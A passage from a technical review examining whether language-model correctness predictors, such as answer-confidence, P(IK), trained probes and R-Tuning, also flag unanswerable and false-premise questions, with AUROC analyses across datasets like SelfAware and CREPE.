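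|---|---|---|---|
| C | 480 | 80% | 384 |
| W | 320 | 30% | 96 |
| U | 200 | 40% | 80 |

The system answers 560 questions, 80 of which (14%) are unanswerable. If it approved 80% of unanswerable questions, the same rate as for C, it would answer 640 questions, 160 of which (25%) would be unanswerable.

The developer's own data wouldn't show the difference. On the 800 answerable questions, the system answers 480 and gets 384 (80%) right. With the unanswerable questions included, accuracy on the questions it answers falls to 69% at the lower approval rate and 60% at the higher one.

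The share of unanswerable questions among those answered depends on how many unanswerable questions users ask, but the approval rate doesn't. With 50 questions in U instead of 200, that share would be 4% at an approval rate of 40%. A low approval rate for U means little without the rate for C, because a predictor that rejects nearly everything will also have one. Wagner therefore defines a rate for each of the three groups.

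Small samples are another problem. In one of Wagner's splits, a filter approved none of 41 unanswerable questions, yet the 95% upper bound on its approval rate was 7%. C can be even smaller when the model is weak. For the 2- and 3-billion-parameter models, the test split had eight correctly answered questions, so a C–U figure computed from them would be very uncertain.

### Good rankings with bad thresholds

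A predictor can score every C question above every U question and still approve all the U questions. Suppose all the C questions score 0.9, all the U questions 0.7 and all the W questions 0.2. A developer who sees only answerable questions might set the threshold at 0.5, which separates C from W without error. The C–U AUROC is 1.0, but the approval rate for U questions is 100%. A threshold of 0.8 would reject the U questions and still approve the C questions, but the developer couldn't learn this from answerable questions alone. The C–U AUROC therefore describes what a developer could achieve with some unanswerable questions for setting the threshold, and the approval rate describes what happens without them.

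Real scores shift in this way. Lavi and colleagues built an answerability detector from the difference between the average hidden states of answerable and unanswerable questions. When they moved it to a new dataset, the two groups stayed apart, but the best threshold changed. Without a new threshold, their detector beat a trained classifier by an average of 8.14% on three of the four unseen datasets. Resetting the threshold using questions from each new dataset raised the average advantage to 9.73%. They attribute the weaker transfer results to "the decision boundary" rather than the signal.

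Among answerable questions, the same score can also mean different things on different datasets. Kamath and colleagues trained a question-answering model on SQuAD, an earlier version of SQuAD 2.0 with only answerable questions. When the model gave its chosen answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but 45% of the time on other datasets. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) likewise finds that chat models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions have unreliable values but rank right answers above wrong ones.

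Sometimes no threshold helps much. Kamath and colleagues also trained a correctness predictor on passage length, answer length and the model's five highest probabilities, using only answerable questions. They then applied it to 4,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, with the threshold that gave the best score. The score counts answerable questions answered correctly and unanswerable questions declined, so a W question earns nothing either way. Declining everything scores 48.9%, and the predictor scored 54.0%. The C questions above the threshold therefore outnumbered the U questions above it by only about 200.

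### Controls

A good C–U result may have an uninteresting cause, such as a difference in style between the two question sets. Each of the usual controls removes a different cause of this kind.

A wording-only classifier sees the text of the questions but nothing from the model. If it separates the groups about as well as a probe does, the probe's result is not evidence of a signal specific to the model's internals. Kamiński and colleagues use a classifier based on word counts, and *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* gives a small language model the question without its passage. To serve as a control for a correctness predictor, the wording-only classifier should be trained on C and W, as the predictor was, before its C–U figure is measured. Otherwise it learns from unanswerable questions that the predictor never saw. Failure to separate the groups is weaker evidence than success, because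 word counts ignore word order and a stronger classifier might find cues that they miss.

CREPE draws both groups of questions from one source, which removes differences in genre. Word counts separate its groups far less well than SelfAware's, though still slightly better than chance. Wagner also excluded CREPE questions longer than 300 characters from both groups. The groups may still differ in topic, since people probably hold more false beliefs about some subjects than others.

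Minimal pairs keep the topic and nearly all the wording fixed. They are the best control for familiarity because a predictor that responds only to Einstein's fame will give questions about his physics prize and his chemistry prize almost the same score. The tester should keep only the pairs whose answerable version is in C and count how often that version scores higher than its partner. Including pairs whose answerable version is in W would bring back the problem with pooling. Goloburda and colleagues extend the pairs to 539 sets of three questions, each set made from one original. GPT-5 rewrote the original to have a single answer, rewrote it again to accept any one of several answers, and then removed key details from the single-answer version to make it unanswerable without clarification. Human annotators checked the results. Editing can leave its own traces, such as shorter questions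 or vaguer words, so tests with minimal pairs still need a wording-only classifier.

A shuffled-label control tests the training and evaluation procedure. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers and a dataset may have only 600 questions, so a probe can fit almost any labels on its training questions. The tester shuffles the training labels, retrains the probe and measures its AUROC on held-out questions. A result well above 0.5 would point to a leak, such as the same question appearing in both training and test data. Kamiński and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52. This control can't show whether a probe relies on surface cues, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the wording.

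For a correctness predictor, the tester should shuffle the labels "correct" and "wrong", retrain the predictor and measure C–U, and repeat this many times. If C and U come from different sources, their hidden states may lie far apart, and a probe pointing in a random direction can separate them well by luck, with either group scoring higher. Over many shuffles C–U should average about 0.5, but it may vary widely. A C–U of 0.75 therefore counts as evidence for an effect of the correctness labels only if few of the shuffled-label probes reach it.

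## Questions nobody can answer, and questions about things that do not exist

SelfAware contains a question about whether we are alone in the universe. Its words and subject are familiar, and a model can easily write a reply. A question about the lifespan of an invented animal, however, includes a name that appears nowhere in the model's training text. A correctness predictor could flag one of these questions but not the other.

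The direct test is to train a predictor on correctness and compare its scores for both kinds of question with its scores for C. Two experiments came close, but each left out part of the comparison. Wagner's experiment is less direct because it used scores that need no training on the model's mistakes, but it gives separate results for C, W and U.

### Answer-confidence on SelfAware

Wagner sampled 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from SelfAware for each of four models, and 120 of each for a fifth. The models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B, 7B and 14B. Each model answered every question once, "in a few words", always picking the most likely token. An answer counted as correct if it matched one of SelfAware's accepted answers. Gemma got only about 42 of its 150 answerable questions right, so its C group is small.

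Wagner then rescaled answer-confidence to have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. On Gemma, the mean was 0.77 for correctly answered questions (C), −0.23 for wrongly answered ones (W) and −0.05 for unanswerable ones (U). The 95% interval for the difference between C and W runs from 0.73 to 1.24, while the interval for the difference between W and U runs from −0.43 to 0.06, which includes zero. On average, answer-confidence therefore scores unanswerable questions far below correctly answered ones and close to wrongly answered ones, as a correctness predictor should.

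Wagner reports the gaps between C and W and between W and U for all five models, and adding the two gaps for each model gives the gap between C and U.

| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly | Mean of C minus mean of W | Mean of C minus mean of U | Rough C–U AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 28% | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30% | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35% | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
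| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37% | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The last column is an estimate, because Wagner doesn't report a C–U AUROC for answer-confidence. It assumes that the scores in each group follow a bell curve and that all three curves have the same spread s. Then

AUROC(C, U) = Φ(gap / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The overall standard deviation is 1, and removing the differences between the group averages leaves s at about 0.95 for Gemma, which gives Φ(0.60), or 0.73. Real log-probabilities are lopsided, so the estimates could be off by several hundredths. If they are roughly right, an unanswerable question outscores a correctly answered one in about a third of pairs for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and in fewer than a fifth for Llama. That is useful for filtering, but it leaves many mistakes.

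Wagner's headline result sounds much worse. A regression that used answer-confidence to separate answerable from unanswerable questions had AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.67, and Wagner concludes that answer-confidence largely misses answerability. But the answerable group includes questions the model gets wrong, so even a perfect correctness predictor would reach only 0.64 on Gemma and 0.71 on Llama. Most of the confusion is between unanswerable questions and answerable ones the model gets wrong, and a system should decline both. The low AUROCs therefore don't mean that the system would approve unanswerable questions as readily as the ones it gets right.

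The pooled figures can also be used to check the estimates in the table. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the pooled AUROC should be 0.66 for Llama and 0.54 for the largest Qwen model, and Wagner measured 0.67 and 0.54. For the smallest Qwen model it should be 0.49, but Wagner measured 0.62. That model's average confidence was higher on unanswerable questions than on questions it answered wrongly, and a regression trained on answerability labels can use that difference. The regression also used first-token entropy.

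Wagner also chose a threshold on answer-confidence for each model, aiming to approve no more than 15% of U and half of W. On separate questions, these thresholds approved 0 to 3 of 41 unanswerable questions for four models, and 1 of 28 for the fifth. But they approved at most 41% of C for any model, and only 12% for Gemma. These shares are imprecise because the C groups in this test contained only 8 to 17 questions. Wagner also needed unanswerable questions to choose the thresholds.

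The U scores are hard to interpret for two reasons. Answer-confidence measures how probable the reply's tokens were, whatever the reply was, so a model that confidently answers "nobody knows" raises the average for U even though it has handled a known unknown well. Wagner also gives only one average for all of U, with no separate figure for such replies.

The other problem is that many of SelfAware's unanswerable questions are open-ended. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, point out that an answer can have a low probability simply because there are many ways to phrase it. They found that perplexity, which is calculated from the average log-probability of the tokens, generally did not predict whether open-ended answers were correct. A philosophical question may get a low score because its answer could begin in many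 ways, and so might an answerable "why" question.

### Asking the model whether it can answer

Wagner also tested elicited P(IK) and P(True) on SelfAware. The table gives the AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions, with C and W pooled. The last column shows what a perfect correctness predictor would score at each model's accuracy.

| Model | Answer-confidence, trained on answerability | Elicited P(IK) | Elicited P(True) | Perfect correctness predictor |
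|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On Gemma, P(IK) averaged 0.77 for answerable questions and 0.24 for unanswerable ones, so a threshold halfway between the two averages would probably flag most of the unanswerable questions. But Gemma answered only 28% of the answerable questions correctly, so 0.77 is far too high as an estimate of its chance of being right.

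Gemma's 0.88 is also higher than a perfect correctness predictor could achieve, which is possible only if P(IK) tends to rank wrongly answered questions above unanswerable ones. Even if every question in C scored above every question in U, the W–U AUROC would have to be at least (0.88 − 0.28) / 0.72, or 0.83. The same calculation gives at least 0.67 for Llama. On these two models, P(IK) depends heavily on whether the question has an answer, although the prompt is about whether the model can answer it correctly. P(IK) therefore partly detects answerability, which helps with known unknowns, but a system that relied on it would probably fail to flag many wrong answers to answerable questions.

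The Qwen results are harder to interpret. Values of 0.59 to 0.66 are slightly below what a perfect correctness predictor would get, but a weak predictor could also produce them. Fu and colleagues' results on factual questions suggest that P(IK) tracks correctness to some extent in Qwen models. Without the C–U figure, which Wagner doesn't give, we can't tell whether these models' P(IK) flags unanswerable questions.

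P(IK)'s score on SelfAware may also partly reflect how the questions are worded. Wagner's word-count classifier separated the dataset's answerable and unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.87, almost the same as P(IK) on Gemma. P(IK) wasn't trained on SelfAware's labels, so it can't have learned the dataset's quirks, but a model may still reply "no" because a question sounds philosophical or asks about the distant future. That is a reasonable cue, but results on SelfAware can't show whether P(IK) would reject a known unknown worded like a trivia question. Kamiński and colleagues found the same problem in KUQ. On CREPE, where both groups of questions come from one forum, the AUROC of Gemma's P(IK) is 0.66, down from 0.88 on SelfAware.

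### Training a model on its own mistakes

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) trained models to express doubt about answers they were likely to get wrong. Each model first answered questions with known answers. It was then fine-tuned on texts containing each question and its correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly or "I am unsure" if it had not. After fine-tuning, the model answers a question and then states whether it is sure. This is a correctness predictor expressed in words, and its labels come entirely from the model's successes and failures.

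They applied this method to OpenLLaMA 3B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B, and tested the resulting models on three sets of unanswerable questions: SelfAware, FalseQA and NEC. NEC has 2,078 questions about invented concepts, such as how long a "Leogoteo" typically lives in the wild. The table shows the share of questions that the models refused. The last two columns give the range over the same three models after ordinary fine-tuning and with no fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues told those comparison models in the prompt that they could refuse.

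| Question set | R-Tuning, 3B | R-Tuning, 7B | R-Tuning, 13B | Ordinary fine-tuning | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfAware (unanswerable part) | 91.0% | 95.5% | 96.6% | 5.2–34.8% | 17.0–28.0% |
| NEC | 95.7% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 1.0–20.6% | 2.0–7.3% |
| FalseQA | 87.3% | 96.6% | 95.9% | 2.1–18.4% | 8.9–24.1% |

Models that answered most unanswerable questions before fine-tuning refused nearly all of them afterwards. This result alone doesn't show that training on correctness is enough, because Zhang and colleagues tested only unanswerable questions, and a model that refuses almost everything would do just as well on them. SelfAware also has answerable questions that they could have used for comparison. They also don't state which training set they used for this test.

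R-Tuning-R, a variant of R-Tuning in which an expression of uncertainty replaces the answer whenever the model was wrong, refused between 97.7% and 99.9% of the questions in the three unanswerable sets. But the smallest model, trained on half the subjects in the multiple-choice test MMLU, also refused 97.6% of the questions in the other half, all of which have answers. If the model had the same training when it was tested on the unanswerable sets, its refusals there are very weak evidence that it can recognize unanswerable questions.

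The 13-billion-parameter model gives a more encouraging result. Zhang and colleagues report how often R-Tuning-R answers questions from ParaRel, a set of simple fact questions such as which country a politician is a citizen of, and how accurate the original model was on the questions R-Tuning-R answers. These figures imply approval rates of about 83% on C and 16% on W for the kinds of question used in training, and about 60% on C and 14% on W for new kinds, with C and W defined by the original model's answers. On the unanswerable sets, the fine-tuned model answered 0.3% of SelfAware, 0.1% of NEC and 0.9% of FalseQA. If the same fine-tuned model produced all these figures, it rejected unanswerable questions far more often than questions in C, and more often than those in W.

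The approval rate for C fell from 83% to 60% just because the kind of question changed. The unanswerable sets differ from ParaRel much more than the two halves of ParaRel differ from each other, so the model may have refused them partly because they were unfamiliar. Testing the model on SelfAware's answerable questions would have shown how much of the refusal was due to unfamiliarity.

The choice of phrases may also have helped. R-Tuning-R's expressions of uncertainty, taken from the list that Yin and colleagues compiled for SelfAware, include "There is no scientific evidence" and "It is difficult to predict", which are natural replies to known unknowns. Training a model to use them for obscure facts could make it more inclined to use them for questions about the future, even if it had learned nothing about its own accuracy.

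### A trained predictor that scores answers

Kapoor and colleagues trained a predictor that, much like P(True), judges an answer after the model has written it. They had LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and their chat versions each answer about 20,000 questions from 16 public datasets, and graded the answers. They then fine-tuned a small set of added parameters so that the model would output the probability that the answer is correct. On open-ended exam questions, the predictor was better than asking the model without this fine-tuning whether the answer was true.

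Kapoor and colleagues then applied both methods to SelfAware. The trained predictor's probabilities were well calibrated on answerable questions, and it gave lower confidence on unanswerable questions than the untrained method did. They conclude that a model could use these low scores to decline to answer.

This is a direct test in that the training labels were about correctness and the test included U. But the paper presents the result as a plot, without AUROCs or approval rates, and the claim in its text compares one predictor with another on the same questions. A predictor that lowered every score would also pass this test. Showing that the predictor flags U would require comparing the scores for U with those for C. Calibration on the answerable questions doesn't show this either, because the scores for those questions include the low ones for W. U could score well above W and still have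 a lower average than under the untrained method.

Another of their experiments suggests that such a predictor learns partly which questions a model tends to get wrong and partly whether a particular answer fits its question. They retrained it with the model's answers replaced by incorrect answer options but kept the original labels for right and wrong, so only the question was still related to the label. The predictor still did surprisingly well, about as well as a probe on the unchanged model, but much worse than the full version.

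Judging whether an answer fits the question might help more with unanswerable questions than knowing which questions a model tends to get wrong. The second ability is useful only if known unknowns resemble difficult questions in the training data, and Kapoor and colleagues chose questions with a single known answer. With the first ability, a predictor trained on many unsupported answers could give a low score to a confident statement of what the fastest transport will be in 2050. Neither ability guarantees a good threshold. On 62 easy programming problems, which were unlike anything in the training data, the trained predictor ranked answers better than the untrained one for all three models tested, but its calibration was slightly worse for two of them.

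Wagner's hidden-state probes would allow a cleaner test. They predicted correctness on SelfAware's answerable questions with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.88, with the highest for the three largest models. Wagner reports no scores for these probes on the unanswerable questions, although the hidden states were already available.

### Questions the model declines by itself

Cencerrado and colleagues found indirect evidence with their question-only probe. Their prompt urged the models to give a definite answer, but some models occasionally replied "I don't know". The probe gave these questions lower scores than the questions the models attempted and got wrong. For Mistral 7B, an "I don't know" about a German royal named Victoria was among the lowest-scoring wrong answers about birth years. Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that their correctness direction is also a confidence direction, and that a model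 declines only when its confidence is very low.

The training procedure explains some of this, because it counted these replies as incorrect, so the questions behind them helped define the low end of the direction. But it counted every other wrong answer the same way, and those questions didn't score as low. The paper shows the pattern in plots for selected models and datasets, without a correlation coefficient.

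All of these questions have answers, so applying the result to unanswerable ones takes an extra inference. If a model would reply "I don't know" to a known unknown, the probe would probably give the question a low score, but the model would have declined anyway. A system needs the predictor for the known unknowns that the model would otherwise answer, and the "I don't know" replies are not evidence about those. The original LLaMA models in Zhang and colleagues' test answered 72% to 83% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, even when allowed to refuse.

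More capable models are better at declining only the unanswerable questions. Yin and colleagues tested whether models express uncertainty on SelfAware's unanswerable questions but not on its answerable ones. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions did better. GPT-4 had the best F1 score, 75.47 out of 100, on a sample of 100 questions. Two human volunteers averaged 84.93, so even people who knew what the test was about disagreed with some of the labels. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the correctness predictors discussed here come from models much smaller than today's best. Wagner makes no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more.

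### Invented countries and real ones

Wagner wrote simple factual questions from a template, some about prominent real countries and some about countries that don't exist. Answer-confidence separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.90, apparently on Gemma 2 2B alone. This figure isn't comparable with Gemma's 0.56 on SelfAware. A model of this size should answer most of the questions about prominent countries correctly, so nearly all the answerable questions are probably in C, and 0.90 is close to a C–U figure. The corresponding estimate for SelfAware is 0.73. Answer-confidence does seem to work better on invented countries, but the gap is smaller than the one between 0.90 and 0.56.

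Wagner attributes the model's low confidence on the invented countries to its recognising them as fictional. A simpler possibility is that the model has no facts about an unfamiliar name, so it spreads its probability over many answers. The same would happen with a real country that the model knows little about. Since the real countries were all prominent, the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

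Another of Wagner's experiments does include obscure real countries, such as Nauru and Comoros. Each group of items contained a well-known country paired with its correct capital, language or currency, the same country paired with a wrong one, and an obscure country. Output-based uncertainty detected the obscure countries at near-chance levels, with AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.55. These figures are lower than expected if unfamiliar names always reduce confidence, but this may be the pooling problem again, because the comparison group included false pairings, which probably also had low confidence.

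The internal signals were much stronger. For Gemma, Wagner used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A score built from 16 selected features detected the obscure countries with AUROCs of 0.93 to 1.00. In 30 groups matched for population, where a measure of prominence was no better than chance, the AUROC was still 0.96. Wagner concludes that the signal reflects more than prominence. However, the training labels marked which countries were obscure, so the score detects unfamiliar entities rather than predicting correctness.

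There is some evidence that features of this sort affect what a model does. Javier Ferrando and colleagues, cited by Cencerrado and colleagues, also used sparse autoencoders on small Gemma models. They found features that distinguish questions the models answer correctly from those they get wrong, and "knowledge-awareness" directions that causally affect whether a model refuses. If a correctness predictor relies on the same features, it should give low scores to questions about invented names. Brzezinka's probes for fabricated entities show that the information is available to such a predictor.

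But a predictor that learned only familiarity would flag questions about the Leogoteo and approve questions about Einstein's chemistry prize. Zhang and colleagues' results allow a rough test. NEC asks about unfamiliar things, while FalseQA asks about familiar things in impossible situations, such as why mice can catch cats. If familiarity matters, the R-Tuning models should approve more of FalseQA than of NEC, and all three did. The 3-billion-parameter model approved 12.7% of FalseQA and 4.3% of NEC, compared with 3.4% and 0.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.1% and 1.8% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

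The training labels could have taught the models to refuse questions with improbable wording. Zhang and colleagues found that the questions a model got wrong were usually less probable than those it got right. For LLaMA 7B on MMLU, the average perplexity (higher means less probable) was 116 for the questions it got wrong and 22 for those it got right. An invented name makes a question less probable, and a false premise, such as a mouse catching a cat, presumably does too. That would explain why the models also refused most of FalseQA, even though its subjects are familiar. If only the familiarity of names mattered, the 3-billion-parameter model should have accepted far more than 12.7% of it.

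## Questions that rest on a false premise

Many false-premise questions contain nothing unfamiliar, and that is the main reason to expect correctness predictors to approve them.

### The argument from familiarity

If correctness predictors give higher scores to questions about familiar things, and false-premise questions usually name familiar things, then predictors should score false-premise questions about as high as the questions a model answers correctly.

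A predictor would refute the claim about scores if, among questions about the same well-known person, it gave low scores to the ones the model gets wrong and higher scores to the rest. Kadavath and colleagues' experiment with hints suggests that their classifier responds to more than familiarity, but the evidence so far refutes only a strong version of the claim. The argument still holds if familiarity raises the score and nothing in a false-premise question lowers it by as much. In a test with minimal pairs, the argument would fail if a predictor scored the question about Einstein's chemistry prize well below the one about his physics prize.

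The claim about names holds for some datasets but not others. *DecoPrompt* (2024), a study of how to reword false-premise questions, uses some questions about people with invented names and others that combine real celebrities with real book titles. The argument applies only to the second kind. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) describes FalseQA's false premises as nonexistent relations between real things, as in a question asking why drinking water causes cancer. CREPE's questions are also mostly about everyday subjects.

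The R-Tuning models' high refusal rates on FalseQA can't test the conclusion, because Zhang and colleagues didn't try the sound half of the dataset.

### Confidence on CREPE

Wagner ran the largest direct comparison, using 500 sound questions and 500 false-premise questions from CREPE's test split. The five models and the prompt were the same as on SelfAware, with a limit of 24 tokens per answer. Wagner also added a premise check, which asks the model whether the question rests "on a false or mistaken premise" and takes the probability of "no" as the score.

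The table gives the AUROC for separating sound questions from false-premise ones, measured on the half of the sample that Wagner did not use for training.

| Score | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-confidence | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Answer-confidence, trained on premise labels | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
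| Elicited P(IK) | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Elicited P(True) | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Premise check | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Word counts | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Regression on hidden states | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Difference between average hidden states | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

With about 250 questions of each kind in the test half, chance can move an AUROC by up to about 0.05 in either direction. Answer-confidence is therefore clearly better than guessing only for the largest model, where a classifier that uses only counts of the question's words does about as well. P(True) does no better than answer-confidence. P(IK) clearly beats that classifier only for Gemma and Llama.

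The two methods that use hidden states scored higher than all the others, but Wagner trained both on premise labels, so neither is a correctness predictor. Their results show that the model's activations contain some information about the premise before the model writes an answer. Wagner reports no CREPE scores for the correctness probes trained on SelfAware.

In the premise check, a model can confidently approve a false premise. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score was 0.93 on sound questions and 0.84 on false-premise ones. A question that scores 0.5 or lower is at least 0.5 below the maximum of 1, but the false-premise questions were only 0.16 below it on average. So at most 32% of them can have scored 0.5 or lower, and a threshold of 0.5 would approve at least 68%.

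A model that answers yes to nearly every question may still rank the questions well. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed logically from some statements. It answered yes every time, although half the conclusions were invalid. The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, and correcting the threshold raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%.

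The same repair would do much less for the premise check. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves with equal spread, the best accuracy any threshold can reach on a balanced set is

accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2)

This gives about 80% for an AUROC of 0.89, close to the 81% that Villuri and colleagues measured. It gives 60% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's premise check, which has an AUROC of 0.64, and 71% for the best hidden-state result in the table, which has an AUROC of 0.78. The premise check therefore has both a badly placed threshold and a weak ranking, and only the threshold is easy to fix.

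### Why near-chance confidence doesn't settle it

Wagner concludes that the models answer questions with false premises just as fluently as sound ones. This fairly describes the averages, but it doesn't establish that a working correctness predictor fails to flag false premises, because nobody graded the answers for correctness. CREPE's reference answers are long forum explanations, with no short accepted answer to match against. The sound questions are therefore a mixture of C and W in unknown proportions.

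The proportions of right and wrong answers could explain the whole result. On SelfAware, the estimated C–U AUROC for Gemma's answer-confidence was 0.73, and the same bell-curve estimate gives about 0.44 for W–U. If both figures carried over to CREPE and Gemma answered one sound question in six correctly, the pooled AUROC would be 0.49, which is what Wagner measured. Gemma answered 28% of SelfAware's answerable questions correctly, and one in six is a believable rate when the answer has to explain something in a few words. The CREPE result is therefore compatible with a predictor that separates false-premise questions fairly well from the questions Gemma gets right.

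Llama fits this explanation less well. Its SelfAware estimates are 0.82 for C–U and 0.54 for W–U. If these held on CREPE, the pooled figure would be at least 0.54 whatever Llama's accuracy. The measured 0.53 is within chance variation of 0.54, but the pooled figure would be that low only if Llama answered hardly any of the sound questions correctly. Otherwise, its confidence must separate C from U less well on CREPE than on SelfAware.

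Answer-confidence may also be uninformative on CREPE's how and why questions, since Kapoor and colleagues found perplexity a poor guide to open-ended answers. In that case, its AUROC would be near 0.5 for any comparison, and the result would have nothing to do with false premises.

These objections apply unequally to the other scores. The model gives P(IK) before it writes an answer, so the many ways to word a reply don't affect the score, but a hard question with a sound premise can still lower it. The premise check avoids both problems, since such a question should pass. Its poor results are good evidence that these models don't reliably report false premises when asked, but a premise check is not a correctness predictor.

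Label errors matter less than one might expect. As Yu and colleagues' human test showed, people often disagree about CREPE's labels. Suppose that a share e of the questions labeled "false premise" are actually sound, that a share f of those labeled "sound" have false premises, and that the errors are unrelated to the score. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − e − f)

If 15% of the labels in each group are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.71, so the hidden-state methods may be better than their scores suggest. Llama's answer-confidence AUROC of 0.53 would correspond to a true value of only 0.54. For a true AUROC of 0.75 to be measured as 0.53, the error rates e and f would have to add up to 0.88, where 1 is random labeling. Annotators disagree about CREPE, but not enough to produce error rates that high.

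### Questions with short answers

Short factual questions would remove most of these difficulties, because a program can mark the answers. Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, built a set of questions that comes close to what the test requires. They took facts from Wikidata, asked a model about each one, and kept only the facts the model got right. Then they replaced the true item in each fact with a false one and put the result into a question template. For example, they turned Einstein's 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics into a question that assumes he won it in 1920.

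The model therefore knows every fact it needs, so ignorance can't explain its errors on the false-premise questions. Llama-2-Chat with 13 billion parameters answered 100% of the direct questions correctly, as the selection guaranteed, but only 24.3% of the false-premise questions about films and 4.8% of those about prizes. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 46.5% and 14.4% on the same two false-premise sets.

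Familiarity alone can't explain accuracy on these questions either. Yuan and colleagues put each film fact into four templates, so the names stayed the same, but the larger model's accuracy was 52.1% on one template and 0.8% on another. Some of that gap may come from the marking rule, which counts an answer as correct only if it includes the true item. Some templates probably prompt the model to mention that item more than others do. For example, "Einstein did not win a prize in 1920" corrects the premise but is marked wrong because it doesn't mention 1921.

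They also tested whether uncertainty predicts which false-premise questions the model gets wrong. Their best measure had an AUROC above 0.9 for the larger model, but computing it requires already knowing the right answer, because it groups the sampled answers by whether they are correct and includes the number of wrong answers in its formula. Its high score therefore isn't evidence that confidence works well on short answers. The two measures that used only the model's probabilities, including one equivalent to answer-confidence, were far less effective.

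Even a good result there would be evidence on a different question, because the test compares false-premise questions the model handled well with ones it handled badly. A C–U comparison also needs sound questions that the model answers correctly. This construction could supply minimal pairs by filling the same template once with the true item and once with the false one, but Yuan and colleagues did not run this comparison.

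*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' devices, gives less direct evidence. The model invented an answer to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, including some about things that don't exist, and declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. A Gemma model invented answers to about 26% of the false-premise questions, and a Llama model to about 13%. The audited model's confidence on ordinary factual questions was close to 100% almost regardless of accuracy. If its confidence is also that high on false-premise questions, hardly any threshold would stop the invented answers. But the published plot covers only the factual questions, and a badly calibrated score can still rank correct answers above wrong ones.

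### How current models respond

Newer and larger models reject more false premises, but the improvement varies by benchmark. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash and several open models of about 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. On (QA)², Gemini ignored or reinforced the false premise in about 15% of its direct answers, compared with 56% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. On Cancer-Myth, a set of patient questions that physicians checked, the figures were 69% and 95%. One Cancer-Myth question asks about guide-dog breeders for a nephew with retinoblastoma, which wrongly implies that the disease always leads to blindness.

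Wang and colleagues also gave the models each presupposition as a separate statement and asked whether it was true. The presuppositions came from Syn-QA², a synthetic set with questions such as what year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. Without supporting documents, the small open models rejected 92% to 98% of the false statements but accepted only 9% to 26% of the true ones. Gemini rejected 92% of the false statements and accepted 74% of the true ones.

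The same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepted most of CREPE's false premises in Wagner's test rejected most true statements in this one. The datasets differ, but the reversal suggests that the form of the request largely determines how often a small model accepts a claim. The Qwen model's accuracy, averaged over true and false statements, was 59%, about the same as the best it could have achieved on CREPE. Gemini averaged 83%, so weak discrimination on these simple facts is at least partly a limitation of small models. Wang and colleagues report no confidence scores, so it is unknown whether Gemini's probabilities would flag the false premises it fails to correct.

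*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) suggests that current models can notice a false premise when they have easy access to the fact that contradicts it. Eliav gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a long text about thousands of invented star systems, guilds and creatures, then asked questions that contradicted it. The models went along with the false premise in at most 8.3% of cases. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it tests reading, not stored knowledge.

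How often false-premise questions come up in practice depends on the users. Wang and colleagues labeled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found that about 13% rested on false premises, roughly half the share in CREPE. If a system's predictor can't tell false-premise questions from valid ones, about 13% of its answers on similar questions would rest on a false premise, unless the model corrected the premise itself.

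### When the model corrects the premise

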